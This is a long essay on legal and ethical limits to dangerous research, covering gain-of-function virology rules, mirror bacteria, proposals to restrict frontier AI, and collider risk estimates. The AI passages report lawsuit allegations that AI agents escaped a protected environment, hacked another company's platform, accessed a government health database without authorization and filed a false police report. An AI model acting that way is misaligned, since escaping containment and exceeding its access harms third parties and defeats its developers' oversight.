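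A journal is a bad place to make the main decision about a dangerous experiment, because by the time an editor sees the manuscript, the virus exists, the laboratory staff know how to make it, and the authors have strong career reasons to publish. An editor can still help limit misuse by readers. In 2013, for example, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper about a botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. The journal left out the genetic sequence and promised to withhold it until an antidote was available.

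Imperiale and Casadevall report that the available antitoxins turned out to work. Withholding the sequence was sensible given what the editors knew, but it kept other scientists from checking the claim or starting work on a treatment. If the threat had been real, people might have died because of the delay. The case shows that a journal can publish a redacted paper when the authors agree, but authors who don't agree can now post a manuscript on a preprint server without peer review, or pay one of the journals that will publish almost anything.

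### The pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, a dangerous flu strain contaminated a harmless sample, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Imperiale and Casadevall write that people worried mostly about terrorists after the anthrax letters of 2001, but that no comparable attack followed, and people outside the security community gradually came to worry more about accidents.

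In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Because the government was controlling only its own spending, it needed no new law, and privately funded work could continue. The pause initially stopped 21 projects. Virologists complained that some were ordinary public health research, such as attempts to develop a mouse in which to test treatments for MERS, and NIH eventually exempted 10 of the 21. The definition was too broad, since roughly half the projects it covered did not belong there, but the exemptions show that officials could correct it.

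Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the pause prevented a pandemic. If, for illustration, each of the 21 projects had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of starting one, the combined chance over three years would be about 0.6%. Even without the pause, there would have been a better than 99% chance that none of them caused a pandemic. A 0.6% chance of a pandemic would still be a very good reason to act, but evidence of that risk has to come from a source other than the history of the pause.

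NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review framework was ready. Under the framework, a panel in the US health department would review proposals for research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and advise on whether to fund them. Case-by-case review restricts research less than a general pause. But the panel reviewed only the projects that funding agencies sent it, a handful in its first five years, and the department did not publish the reviewers' names.

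The words "reasonably anticipated" also appear in the board's definition of dual-use research, and Imperiale and Casadevall consider them its main weakness. They think most scientists, reviewers and editors are unable to make the risk assessment these words require. The definition worked well for excluding whole fields, such as cancer research, but poorly for deciding what to include.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned bat coronaviruses. NIH funded experiments in Wuhan, China, through a US non-profit, and had decided that neither the pause nor the later framework covered them, because it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous to people. One of the altered viruses later made mice with human cell receptors sicker than the original virus did. Critics said the project should have gone to the review panel, while NIH maintained that nobody could have anticipated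 the result. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it, so the episode is not evidence about how the pandemic began. It shows that the official who decides whether a project needs review may have more power than the panel that reviews it.

### From review to prohibition

| US rule | Work it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed agents and toxins | Review by the agency and the institution, and a plan to reduce the risk |
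| Pause of 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | No new federal money |
| Framework of 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Review by the health department before funding |
| Policy of 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus work that might produce a pathogen with pandemic potential | Review at two levels of strictness |
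| Executive order of 2025 | Making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or contagious, with significant consequences for society | Suspension of existing work and no new applications |
| Policy of 2026 | Seven kinds of change to any biological agent, with significant consequences for society | No federal money, and review of doubtful cases |

The Biden administration's 2024 policy was meant to fix the earlier definitions. It covered more studies than the previous rules but was narrower than an earlier proposal (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). It did not directly regulate private research but, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), it said that institutions receiving any federal money for life sciences should apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists. Universities had a year to prepare.

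On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function" research. NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May withdrew the agency's instructions for that policy and announced that it would accept no further applications for such research. In June, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would terminate projects that met the definition if foreign institutions were conducting them in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the others at least until a new policy was in force. The suspension also covered unfunded collaborations.

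The White House had 120 days under the order to write that policy and missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and saw no practical reason for the delay. Nickels wanted tighter rules, so researchers on both sides of the dispute had grounds to complain about the delay. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

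About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an escaped strain is unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe. These projects may have been suspended partly because the order covers experiments that make a pathogen resistant to drugs, and scientists who study tuberculosis often need to know how resistance arises. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

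The 2026 policy makes the ban permanent for federally funded research that meets its definition, but the definition depends on several judgements. An outcome counts as a potential result of an experiment if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". The US Government's examples of consequences for society range from the uncontrolled spread of a disease to trade losses in an important farm commodity. Such losses are a reasonable concern for an agriculture department, but they are far below any definition of catastrophic risk. A footnote adds that officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so the promise of a vaccine could affect whether an experiment is forbidden.

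In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter controls, said the policy could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. Lipsitch's criticism carries more weight because he supports the policy's aim. The American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the society would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training, which a human rights lawyer would recognize as a claim that a milder measure would work.

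In its official summary, the government promises "a single, clear standard" in place of complex and subjective policies. The new rules do fix one defect, the reliance on lists of pathogens. Imperiale and Casadevall compared list-based policies to searching under a lamppost, because dangers may come from organisms that nobody thought to list, such as Zika virus or a fungus. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, identifies the main change as a definition based on consequences, which can cover such organisms. Published examples and a quick ruling for anyone who asks would make up for some of the definition's vagueness.

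Scientists are still waiting for the details of the policy. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance (until 17 November 2026), and another gives them 180 (until mid-January 2027). A week after the earlier date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the flagged research as paused until NIH established its own requirements. In its July 2026 notice, NIH had said only that it was working towards implementation. Some laboratories have therefore been unable to use their grants for well over a year, and how much longer the suspension lasts depends on how quickly officials write the guidance.

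A new president can also reverse all of this as easily as the last one did. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full chamber that September, would put a federal board in charge of funding decisions. A statute would give scientists more stability and courts a clearer text to interpret, though this one, too, would cover only federally funded work.

### The German Ethics Council and the committees Germany got

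The influenza papers also worried the German government, which asked the German Ethics Council what to do. The council is an independent body that advises the government and parliament. Its 2014 opinion on biosecurity recommended better education, a national code of conduct and legislation (Salloch, 2018, *The dual use of research ethics committees*). The legislation would define dual-use research of concern and require scientists planning such work to consult a national commission. Several council members wanted a federal authority with the power to approve or refuse projects.

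The council justified limiting a constitutionally protected freedom by citing the constitution's protection of life and health. It also wanted parliament to define the research in question, so that scientists would know in advance when the duty to consult applied. This duty would interfere little with their freedom, because the commission would give advice and the scientist would make the final decision. The proposal is therefore easy to defend as proportionate, but it would not stop an overconfident scientist from ignoring the advice. Some members wanted to require approval, which would prevent this but need a stronger justification.

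Germany's scientific organizations preferred to govern themselves. In the same year, the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the National Academy of Sciences published their own recommendations and set up a joint committee to promote them. They asked universities and institutes to adopt ethics rules and have a committee advise on security-relevant research. Some institutions created new committees, and others gave the task to existing ones, which mainly protect patients in medical studies. Salloch found that, as of March 2018, some institutions were still planning their arrangements and others did not intend to assess such research.

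Salloch argues that these committees are poorly suited to the job. Professional ethics mainly governs the profession's own members, but the people who might misuse a result are often outsiders. A typical medical ethics committee has doctors, a lawyer and an ethicist, but nobody who knows what terrorists can do, and the security services are unlikely to share secret intelligence with a university hospital. Its scientific members also belong to a system that rewards new results. She would keep the committees for education and collegial advice, and add state oversight for the most dangerous work.

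Her objection about expertise is convincing, although a national commission would have the same problem unless the security services cooperated with it. The conflict of interest is harder to judge. The Cambridge residents' conclusions in 1977 suggest that outsiders do not always disagree with scientists, and Salloch gives no example of a German committee approving something it should have stopped. She notes that there is only anecdotal evidence about how the committees handle cases. Arık and Michl (2025), in *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*, still describe such committees as voluntary, advisory and just beginning to create standards. A decade after the council's opinion, Germany's system hardly interfered with freedom of research, but there was no good way to know whether it reduced any risk.

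Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that policymakers treat research as dangerous in itself, when the danger depends heavily on who has it and what else they can do. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with someone experienced, not by reading papers. Even well-funded government weapons programmes struggled for lack of it. If they are right, a committee or statute that sorts papers into safe and dangerous ones will often restrict work that no terrorist could use. The argument offers little reassurance about accidents, however, because a laboratory with the skill to make a dangerous virus could also release it by mistake.

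### Giving up mirror life in advance

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things normally use only one. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but for years some scientists considered making one an attractive long-term goal.

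In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published an article in *Science* asking other researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations might not be able to attack them either. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They wanted funders not to support this goal unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

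Like Berg's letter, the appeal had no legal force. The 2026 US policy gave it some legal force by naming the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal funding. When Huxiu reported on the policy in September 2026, no government had banned the research through legislation, and scientists disagreed about the prohibition.

Much of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 appeal did not object to them. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on such molecules while opposing any attempt to create a mirror organism. A mirror ribosome, which would let scientists make mirror proteins in quantity, is a harder case because it would be useful for medicine but also a large step towards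 a living mirror cell. The US definition covers research with a "substantial risk" of achieving a forbidden result, but it is unclear how close to a complete organism the work must come to meet that test.

Stopping work toward a mirror bacterium this early has large advantages. No laboratory holds one that could leak, no patients are waiting for a treatment that only a complete mirror bacterium could provide, and scientists can redirect their careers before they have spent decades on the goal. But the evidence of danger is much thinner than it was for bird flu. Nobody can test how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one, so the warning depends on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and isolated mirror molecules.

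One group could still break a worldwide understanding, but for now doing so would take years, a lot of money and many specialists, which would be hard to hide from funders and colleagues. This protection will weaken as other scientists make the components for legitimate reasons and the remaining steps become cheaper. Funders who want the restraint to last will probably have to agree on a stopping point well before anyone is ready to assemble the cell.

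## Case histories from artificial intelligence: proposals to slow or ban research

The US government could stop much of the riskiest virology by withholding grants, but doing so would barely slow the most advanced AI research. A few companies do most of that research with money from investors and customers, and they decide for themselves what to publish. To stop them, a government would need a law or a court order.

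Researchers at these companies first look for better methods. The company then uses those methods to train a model on thousands of specialized chips, gradually adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Finally, it may release the model and publish papers about it. The main proposals restrict different parts of this process.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
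|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Release and use, with extra duties for the largest models |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | Public statement, October 2025 | "Development", which it does not define |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Proposal, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research, including teaching and publishing it |
| Moratorium on artificial consciousness | Proposal, 2021 | Research, including any training that knowingly risks creating consciousness |
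| Nonprofits' suit in California | Filed in November 2026 | Development and release |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI | Filed in September 2026 | Development of new models without independent safeguards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in the US Congress in 2026 | Models that the government can show to be an imminent danger |

### The research exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates AI as a product. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into use. The second exclusion matters more to companies because it applies even to commercial work. The Act's preamble cites respect for freedom of science.

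A model built for research loses the first exclusion if its maker starts selling it. The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out unreleased hiring software on real job applicants can't rely on it. Data protection law and other EU rules still apply inside the laboratory.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These requirements do not forbid the training, and they may not apply at all to a company that uses the model only internally.

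This leaves a gap for accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the nonprofits' suit, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents, but that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

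The exclusion makes sense when the danger comes from what customers do with a model, but much less sense when a model can do damage while its makers are still testing it. A 2025 California law partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This adds some paperwork for researchers but doesn't stop any experiment.

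### From a one-sentence appeal to a draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

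The statement doesn't mention freedom of research. It also doesn't define development, so one signatory may want to limit giant training runs while another wants to ban papers about better algorithms. Requiring a scientific consensus reverses the usual burden of proof, since nobody could go ahead until most experts agreed that development was safe. Requiring public support would make research depend on majority opinion, which is easier to defend when the majority is refusing a risk of death than when it merely dislikes a subject.

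Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, and some freely downloadable models had already exceeded 10²⁴ by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

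The treaty would also restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the computing power it needs, as well as research on better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research within their borders and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

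Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary here because a limit on computing power stops working if algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

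This is the kind of argument a proportionality test requires, because it explains why a milder measure would fail. It is a good argument for restricting methods that save a lot of computing power, provided that superintelligence is as dangerous as the plan's proponents believe. The rest of the plan is harder to defend. The international office could change the categories of restricted research as technology changed, so scientists might struggle to know in advance what was illegal. Although the office would help by answering their questions, a university might still cancel a seminar on new training methods to be safe.

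Enforcement would also intrude on researchers' lives. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work. Officials might interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

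Scher and colleagues cite as precedents US laws on nuclear secrecy and the export controls on encryption, which Bernstein later challenged. These precedents show that governments have restricted research, but not that the restrictions were lawful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the *Progressive* case left the constitutional question about nuclear secrets unresolved. They also concede that governments could abuse the monitoring they propose, though they think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be more dangerous.

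The halt in the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could last for decades, so some scientists would spend their whole careers under it. They designed the treaty for models that could not yet do much AI research. They warned that once models could, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. Companies' models now do a growing share of AI research, so a treaty signed today would probably have to restrict more than the 2025 draft does.

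### A moratorium for the sake of the machines

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He wants to protect the AI itself, because a conscious machine might suffer. People could copy such a machine easily, so a single mistake might create suffering on an enormous scale. Metzinger wants researchers to work out which kinds of system could suffer and to narrow the ban as they learn more. Depending on what they found, the ban might end early or continue beyond 2050.

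Metzinger's proposal would affect few laboratories if it banned only attempts to build a conscious machine. But it also covers research that "knowingly risks" creating one, which could include much of the industry because experts disagree about what consciousness requires. A company that thought its next language model had a 1% chance of being conscious would knowingly take that risk by training it. The proposal would need to set a minimum probability, and no accepted theory of consciousness yet provides a way to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious.

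Human rights law also offers less support for Metzinger's proposed moratorium than for limits on research meant to prevent a pandemic. Machine suffering is not a catastrophic risk in the usual sense, because it need not harm any human. The ICESCR allows limits on rights to promote the general welfare, which lawyers would normally take to mean the welfare of people. Germany had a similar problem with animal experiments, because its constitution protected research but did not mention animals. Parliament added animal protection to Article 20a in 2002, and it might have to amend the constitution again to protect machines before it could enforce the moratorium.

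### Asking courts to stop AI development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

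Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful in their suit. The suit covers research as well as products, because two of the practices are developing AI that improves itself and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a document for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider had no such warnings to quote,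 because the physicists running it insisted that it was safe.

Executives' guesses are still weak evidence of the size of the danger, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. The incidents in the complaint are better evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their models. They include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. But these incidents are far from showing that the next model could kill everyone.

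The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted the same kind of argument from a doctors' association in 2023, in a dispute with a health insurer. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about suing before a disaster happens.

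A judge could forbid the release of systems that hack computers, much as judges forbid other unsafe products. An order against developing human-level AI would be harder to write, because researchers disagree about what counts as human-level. The companies could object that they cannot tell which experiments the order covers. The order would also not affect laboratories in China. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

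Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September he asked the judge to stop the company from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. The pause was formally voluntary, so no state had restricted OpenAI's research, but the company announced it while Florida was asking a court to do so.

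Claims Journal also describes suits that eight other states brought against OpenAI in October. The states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting outside supervision, but the eight states' condition might amount to a ban because nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment.

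### Who has to prove the danger

In October 2026 The Next Web reported on a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

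The draft requires the government to justify its restriction and an independent judge to check the reasons, and a human rights lawyer would like both requirements. Its weakness is the word "imminent", which is a poor fit for AI models, just as the UN Human Rights Committee's demand for an immediate connection to harm is a poor fit for scientific papers. A model might be able to help an amateur make a contagious virus years before anyone tried. If the company let people download the model in the meantime, no later order could recall the copies. Requiring the government to show that the danger was serious and plausible would keep the burden on it without making it wait too long.

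The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, is stricter. It would forbid companies to deploy their most powerful systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, whether or not anyone had shown those systems to be dangerous. This would intrude on every large developer, but only modestly, and it could give the government the evidence it needs for a narrower ban. Congress may well change its approach in 2027. Swenson reports that the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November's elections, are stressing the need to regulate AI.

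### When slowing down may be illegal

Berg and his colleagues could agree to postpone their experiments without needing legal justification. Competing companies have less freedom to do this, because an agreement to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying customers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence is the executives' public support for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

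Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives who fear the same danger may each call for a slowdown independently. An actual agreement would be much riskier legally, even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe structures. It held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

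Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from agreeing to pause together, the mildest way of slowing AI down. Each company may pause alone, but doing so gives its rivals an advantage. A formal exemption allowing companies to coordinate could solve this, but it might also help the largest ones keep out competitors. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

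### Does a company have freedom of research?

The argument for protecting companies is that freedom of research covers an activity, whoever pays for it. An engineer at Google who looks for a better way to train models is doing much the same thing as a professor at Stanford. If the right covered only universities, a government could dictate most frontier AI research without having to justify itself. Companies also produce scientific knowledge that others use. Google researchers, for example, published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

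Corporate AI researchers have little of the freedom that a right to freedom of research is supposed to protect. Their employer can choose the question, stop the project and keep the results secret. Secret results can't benefit from the open criticism that Mill valued, and other scientists can't build on them. It is odd for a company to invoke its engineers' freedom against government regulation if it may forbid them to publish. A training run for a commercial product also looks more like manufacturing than research, and governments routinely regulate manufacturing.

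A company's rights depend on the legal system and sometimes on where the company is based. The European Court of Human Rights lets companies rely on freedom of expression. Germany's Basic Law extends fundamental rights to domestic companies where the nature of the right allows it, and many German lawyers think this includes industrial research. An American company could not rely on this directly, but its researchers in Germany could invoke their own rights. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts complaints only from individuals, who may argue that a measure against their company violated their own rights. The EU Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, which governments can usually limit more easily than freedom of research.

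American companies have free speech rights, but US courts have not recognized a constitutional right to do experiments, either for companies or for professors. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in a suit about a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that free speech cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if OpenAI wins, the ruling will concern what a chatbot tells its users, so it will not establish a right to train the next model.

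The best approach is to protect work according to how closely it resembles open inquiry. A company's researchers have a strong claim to protection when they want to test and publish a new idea, and the company has a weaker one when it trains a secret model for sale. Under this approach, a government could easily justify requiring safety tests before a commercial training run, but would need much better reasons to forbid the underlying research. Cases in between would be hard to judge, because companies often learn how a method works by training a product with it.

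### Is releasing a model's weights publication?

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and pass it on. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others let people download the weights.

Scientists have good reasons to regard releasing a model's weights as publication. They need the weights to check a company's claims and to study the model's inner workings, including any dangerous tendencies. A paper that describes a model without providing it is like a report on a fossil that nobody else may examine. US courts have also protected source code, and information more generally, as speech.

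In one respect, releasing a model's weights is closer to handing out a machine than to explaining how it works. Most people who download weights want to use the model and will never study them. A dangerous virology paper doesn't give its readers laboratory skill, but a capable model can supply some of the expertise itself, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

The US and the EU have treated openly published models differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted any that were already published, including those free to download. US export law usually exempts published information. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The EU AI Act treats offering a model for public download as placing it on the market. It exempts open models from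 some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

Even if weights count as speech, a court could follow *Corley*, the DVD case, and uphold a narrow restriction aimed at what the model does. The restriction would be easier to defend if independent scientists could still study the model on secure computers. Such access would preserve much of the scientific benefit, although whoever controlled it might turn away critics, and researchers in poorer countries might have trouble getting it.

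These arguments apply only to the weights. A paper explaining a more efficient way to train models is speech in the ordinary sense, and people can read it, criticize it and learn from it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop countries from publishing such a paper if the international office had prohibited the research. To answer a free speech challenge, the treaty's defenders would have to show that publishing the method was itself too dangerous, since they could not compare the paper to a machine.

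## Estimates of how dangerous the research is

A government that restricts an experiment has to show that the danger is serious and plausible. The largest disasters have no past cases to count, so estimates rely on indirect evidence, such as the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, a few laboratory infections or expert opinion.

### What the Moon can prove about a collider

In the 1970s, physicists at Berkeley wondered whether colliding heavy nuclei might create an abnormal kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Kapusta (2008) recalls in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that a committee dismissed the danger in a one-page report in 1979, about five years after experiments with lighter nuclei had begun. When he later asked the laboratory for a copy, it had no official record of the report.

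Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was more thorough in 1999, before it started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Its director asked four physicists to examine the disaster scenarios. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, focuses on the scenario involving a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. If a stable, negatively charged strangelet came to rest in ordinary matter, it might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into the same kind of matter.

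Jaffe and colleagues thought theory alone ruled this out, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Over about 5 billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have hit iron on the Moon's surface roughly 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets even very rarely, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

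As with black holes, the comparison is imperfect because a collider's products may move more slowly than those of cosmic rays. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that a fast strangelet on the Moon might break up before it stopped. Gold is also much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. The limit therefore depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's. The last column multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive.

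| Collisions on the Moon that count as equivalent | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |

In the last case, the Moon's survival sets no limit. Jaffe and colleagues took the first case most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. They acknowledged that on worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and ultimately relied on theory.

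Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, put the chance of disaster at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over ten years. They reasoned that strangelets made by cosmic rays colliding in space would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument fails if a strangelet could last long enough to stop inside the Earth but not for the millions of years a star takes to form.

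### Kent's objection

One in 50 million sounds reassuring. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so this limit could not by itself show that the machine was safe enough. De Rujula, who had led CERN's panel on the question, called the multiplication "absurd". But Dar and colleagues had also written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over those 50 million decades, a risk of one in 50 million per decade would make the Earth's destruction likely, and the limit does not rule out a risk that high.

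The first version of the Brookhaven report contained a similar mistake. It described an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe, which allows 600,000 expected deaths, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed such remarks after Kent complained. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

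Kent said that 120 is the most the evidence allows, not an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill. The true risk may be zero, and he thought it was zero if current theory is correct. His calculation is a good reply to anyone who cites the limit alone as proof of safety, but it doesn't address Jaffe and colleagues' theoretical case, which he set aside.

To find a better standard, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste. They allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the world's population of 6 billion gives a maximum chance of global catastrophe of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations, he lowered the limit to 10⁻²².

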